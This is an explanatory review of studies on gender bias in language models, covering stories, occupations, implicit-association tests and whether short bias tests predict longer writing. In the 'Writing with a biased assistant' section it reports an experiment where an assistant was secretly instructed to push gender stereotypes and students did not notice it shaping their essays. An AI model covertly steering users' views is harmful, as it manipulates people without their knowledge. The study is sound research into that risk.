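The stories with no trait are the baseline here, like the prior probability in a masked model. GPT-4o's gap of 0.432 means that about 72% of gendered words were male before the prompt mentioned any trait. A female-typed trait lowered this to about 61% and a male-typed trait raised it to 76%. The raw figures would make empathy and assertiveness both look male, but the changes from the baseline distinguish them.

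In all but the smallest model, the two kinds of trait moved the gap in opposite directions. Across the five models, the change matched the stereotype 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The match was more frequent in larger DeepSeek models.

When the traits were positive, however, even male-typed ones moved the stories slightly toward women, by an average of 0.10. This could matter for "brilliant" and "smart", because a model may associate praise in general with women and intelligence with men. The two associations would then pull each word in opposite directions.

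The sizes of these effects are less certain than their directions, because some of the published figures are inconsistent. Masoudian and colleagues report an average gap of 0.150 for the 70B model across all single-attribute prompts, but the table implies gaps of 0.161 for female-typed traits and 0.530 for male-typed ones. If each attribute had the same number of stories, the four remaining attributes would need an average gap of −1.02 to produce an overall average of 0.150, and the lowest possible value is −1. The method also doesn't record which character has the trait, so a story about an assertive girl and her three brothers counts as mostly male.

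### More women in the same roles

By contrast, story prompts about occupations mostly produce female main characters. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story about a character with one of 106 jobs, ran each prompt 75 times, and inferred the main character's gender from the name. Women typically made up between 65% and more than 80% of the main characters, depending on the model. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the jobs, while men did so in only five.

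The order of the jobs was still conventional. Chen and colleagues ranked the jobs from most male to most female in each model's stories, and compared the ranking with US employment figures and with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems. The measure was Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

GPT-4o's tau was 0.57 with people's ratings and 0.54 with employment. A tau of 0.57 means that about 78% of pairs of jobs were in the same order, ignoring ties. All ten models matched the ratings slightly better than the employment figures, by 0.03 to 0.12.

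A model can write about women most of the time and still keep the stereotyped gender differences between jobs. Similarly, a model whose stories contain more brilliant women than brilliant men might still associate "brilliant" with men more strongly than it associates "kind" with men.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the surplus of women comes from the extra training before release. They point to GPT-2 XL, an older model without that training, which made 82% of its main characters men. That is weak evidence because GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size, age and training text. Comparing one model before and after the extra training would be a fairer test.

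This study and Masoudian and colleagues' study both tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but found opposite gender defaults. The models favour women as main characters in stories about jobs, but use mostly male words in simple children's stories. The studies used different prompts and counted different things, so both results could be correct. A researcher therefore can't measure a single default for GPT-4o and subtract it from every later result.

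### Bedtime stories for a son or a daughter

*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, November 2026), the largest of these studies of trait language, asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words. The prompt specified the storyteller, such as a grandmother or a teacher, and the family's country of origin, and called the listener a son or a daughter. It did not mention the child's interests. With 12 storytellers, 35 countries and five attempts at each combination, the researchers collected 62,873 usable stories.

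They counted words listed in published dictionaries. The percentages in the last column are adjusted for story length and for differences between combinations.

| Kind of word | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| High ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| High assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
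| High sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| High morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |

High ability is the category closest to "brilliant" and "smart". Its 13.0% increase equals 0.12 on a natural-log scale, about a fifth of the 0.59 male lean of "brilliant" in students' reviews of professors. The comparison is rough because it sets a whole category against a single word, but the stories' lean is clearly modest.

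It is also very consistent. In all 35 countries and for all 12 storytellers, stories for sons contained more agency words and fewer communion words. To summarise the contrast for each model, the researchers subtracted the log ratio for communion from the log ratio for agency:

$$0.082 - (-0.069) = 0.151$$

The balance between agency and communion words was 16.3% more agentic in stories for sons. Of the 15 models with enough usable stories, 14 showed a statistically significant difference in this direction. Mistral 7B scored close to zero (0.025), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest (0.402). Sonnet 4.6 was one of the most recent models in the study, so this difference doesn't necessarily shrink as models improve.

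The figures are less informative about what happens in the stories. Three people read 50 matched pairs and judged which story emphasized each quality more. Their judgments correlated well with the word counts for communion (0.67), but hardly at all for ability (0.04). A story can contain more words such as "clever" without having a cleverer hero, especially since the counts cover every character. The ability result therefore shows a difference in vocabulary, and there is little evidence that readers would notice a difference in how capable the characters seem.

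Muthukumarana and colleagues also found that a classifier could identify from the internal state of Llama 3.2 3B whether the prompt mentioned a son or a daughter, with at least 99.75% accuracy. But replacing that state with the one from the opposite prompt had no clear effect on the model's use of agency or communion words. The researchers changed only one position in the text and one layer at a time, so gender information elsewhere in the model could have affected its word choice. Still, a model can store gender in an easily readable form without that particular copy determining its adjectives.

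All of these story studies are in English. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) extends the approach to children's stories in eight languages.

### Models that pass direct tests

The later training that makes models more polite may also hide associations from simple tests. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4 did very well on standard tests of bias. For example, when a question didn't contain enough information to choose between two social groups, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time.

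The next test was indirect and modelled on the Implicit Association Test. The model had to put one of two labels next to each word in a list. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned "boy" to five of seven sciences, including physics and engineering, and "girl" to five of seven humanities and arts subjects.

In a second test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then decided which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. It tended to choose Julia for weddings and Ben for management.

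Bai and colleagues ran more than 33,000 prompts on eight models, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the tests of associations and decisions each showed significant bias for 19 of the 21, though the bias in decisions was weaker. All eight models linked science with boys, but the study didn't test brilliance separately. These results contrast with those of the direct tests, much as people's reaction times contrast with their stated views on brilliance.

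These tests make the model choose, for example by labeling physics "boy" or "girl", and don't let it answer that the question makes no sense. The results therefore show which way the model leans when it has to choose, rather than how often gender would affect an ordinary answer. The researchers tested the models between December 2023 and May 2024, and companies have since replaced all of them.

Evidence on more recent models points in several directions. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on 40 phrases. It compared how often each model gave stereotypically masculine phrases to women with how often it gave stereotypically feminine phrases to men:

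- **Masculine phrases crossed over more often:** Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4.
- **Feminine phrases crossed over more often:** Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6. Qwen3.6 never gave a masculine phrase to a woman.
- **No significant difference:** GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Llama 4 Scout, Grok 4.1 Fast and Microsoft Copilot.

The models in the last group may still use stereotypes. A model that always gave masculine phrases to men and feminine phrases to women would also show no difference, because both rates would be zero. The tests compare whole groups of phrases, so they don't show whether "brilliant" or "smart" leans masculine or feminine. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (p = 0.034) is weak evidence, since at least one of ten tests would reach the usual threshold by chance about 40% of the time.

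If that result is real, it is hard to reconcile with the bedtime stories. Sonnet 4.6 was relatively likely to give masculine phrases to women, yet it had the largest stereotyped difference between stories for sons and daughters.

### Whether short tests predict longer text

Such conflicts raise doubts about whether a short test can predict what a model will write. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared the two directly, using gender and occupations. Two of their measures start from *d*, the probability of a male outcome minus the probability of a female one, for each of 40 jobs:

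$$\text{skew} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{40}}{40} \qquad \text{neutrality} = \frac{|d_1| + |d_2| + \dots + |d_{40}|}{40}$$

If a model made every engineer a man and every nurse a woman, and there were equal numbers of each, its skew would be 0 but its neutrality score would be 1, the worst possible. The third measure, stereotype, records how closely the model's choices match the majority gender in each job.

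In the short tests, the model completed phrases such as "accountant is" or identified who a pronoun referred to. In the longer tests, it wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary customers, and paragraphs for people learning English.

Llama 2 came in three sizes, and the middle one was the least biased on all three short tests. Across the nine combinations of measure and longer writing task, it was the least biased only twice, fewer than the three times expected from picking a size at random. Results also differed between the writing tasks, so low bias in bedtime stories is a poor predictor of low bias in customer profiles.

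In the published version of their study, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) tested nine models and found no significant correlation between the short, standard measures and the longer tasks. With only nine models, an ordinary correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. It probably would have detected one strong enough for the short measures to reliably predict results on the longer tasks.

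Results also differ from one short test to another. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* that widely used bias evaluation methods rank the same models differently.

These studies examine whether a test can identify the most biased model. Studies of trait adjectives usually compare words within one model to see which lean more male. A test that is useless for comparing models could still be adequate for comparing words, as Chen and colleagues' results suggest. The models they tested differed a lot in how many women they wrote about, but all ranked the jobs in broadly the same way as people.

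Bai and colleagues' results offer more support for short tests, since they report that word associations correlated with biased decisions. But they designed each decision to match an association they had already tested, which makes agreement more likely than it would be in everyday use. None of these studies measures whether a masked model's gender association for "brilliant" predicts anything a generative model writes.

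### Writing with a biased assistant

People who use a model might correct the bias in its text. In June 2026, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues tested this with 123 university students in *Contaminated Collaboration*. Each student read a short biography of a recent graduate and wrote a career plan for them. The men's and women's biographies differed only in names and pronouns. Some students worked alone, some used Llama 3.3 70B with instructions to ignore gender stereotypes, and others used the same model with secret instructions to follow them.

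A classifier then labelled each sentence as agentic or communal. The table shows the average share of agentic sentences and the percentage of essays that recommended a job stereotypical of the person's gender.

| Assistance | Agentic, men | Agentic, women | Gap | Stereotyped job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 45% |
| Neutral model | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 39% |
| Biased model | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 71% |

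The biased assistant made the students' descriptions of women less agentic and left their descriptions of men about the same. None of the 42 students who used it reported anything unusual about its suggestions, and they rated its influence slightly lower than students with the neutral assistant rated theirs.

Hossain and colleagues also suggest that a neutral assistant may reduce people's own stereotyping. The averages are consistent with this, but the evidence is weak. The share of stereotyped jobs was 39% with the assistant and 45% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.656). The gap in agentic language fell by 0.085, only about 1.2 times the standard error. Most of that drop came from less agentic essays about men, since essays about women barely changed. Students who used the neutral assistant also recommended typically male jobs for most people of either gender,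 about 60% of the women and 62% of the men.

The experiment can't show how much the students' own thinking changed, because they could use the assistant's wording in their essays and some of the effect may be copying. The biased assistant was also extreme by design. When it wrote essays by itself, the gap between men and women was 0.343, compared with 0.019 for the neutral version.

### How much a small lean matters

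The main argument for taking small leans seriously is that models write so much. OpenAI reported in 2021 that GPT-3 alone was producing 4.5 billion words a day, and more than a billion people now use AI. No one would notice a 13% difference in words about ability in one bedtime story, but a child who hears hundreds could absorb the pattern. Children also seem to acquire the brilliance stereotype at about six, a common age for bedtime stories.

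Small gender associations across many adjectives could also add up if they point the same way. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* suggests that several stereotypes, including the belief that men are better at maths, may be parts of one broader association between men and abstract ideas. If so, correcting a single adjective would leave most of that association in place.

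Selection can also enlarge a small difference. Suppose software scores equally good job applicants, and it scores men a tenth of a standard deviation higher on average. If an employer interviews only applicants above a cutoff that 1% of the women pass, about 1.3% of the men will pass it. Men would be about 30% more likely to get an interview, although a typical man and a typical woman would have almost the same score.

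A single word's gender association is a poor guide to whether any of this will happen. It can reverse between "smart" and "smartest", or between two copies of a model that differ only in their random seed. The broader measures are more stable, but they don't reliably predict which model will write the fairest stories.

Details about the person may matter more than the model's associations. The bedtime prompts gave only the child's gender, the storyteller and the country, so the model had little else to base a story on. In the student experiment, the neutral assistant was given a full biography, and its own essays about men and women hardly differed. The two studies used different models and measures, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the small, non-significant differences that Shrestha and colleagues found for traits in Llama 3.1.

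Detecting how a neutral assistant's small gender gap affects people's writing would take a far larger experiment than the student one, which used a deliberately biased assistant. The neutral assistant's gap was 0.019, or about 0.115 standard deviations. Even if all of it carried over into people's writing, researchers would need roughly 1,200 essays about men and 1,200 about women for an 80% chance of detecting it. Each group in the student experiment had about 20 of each.
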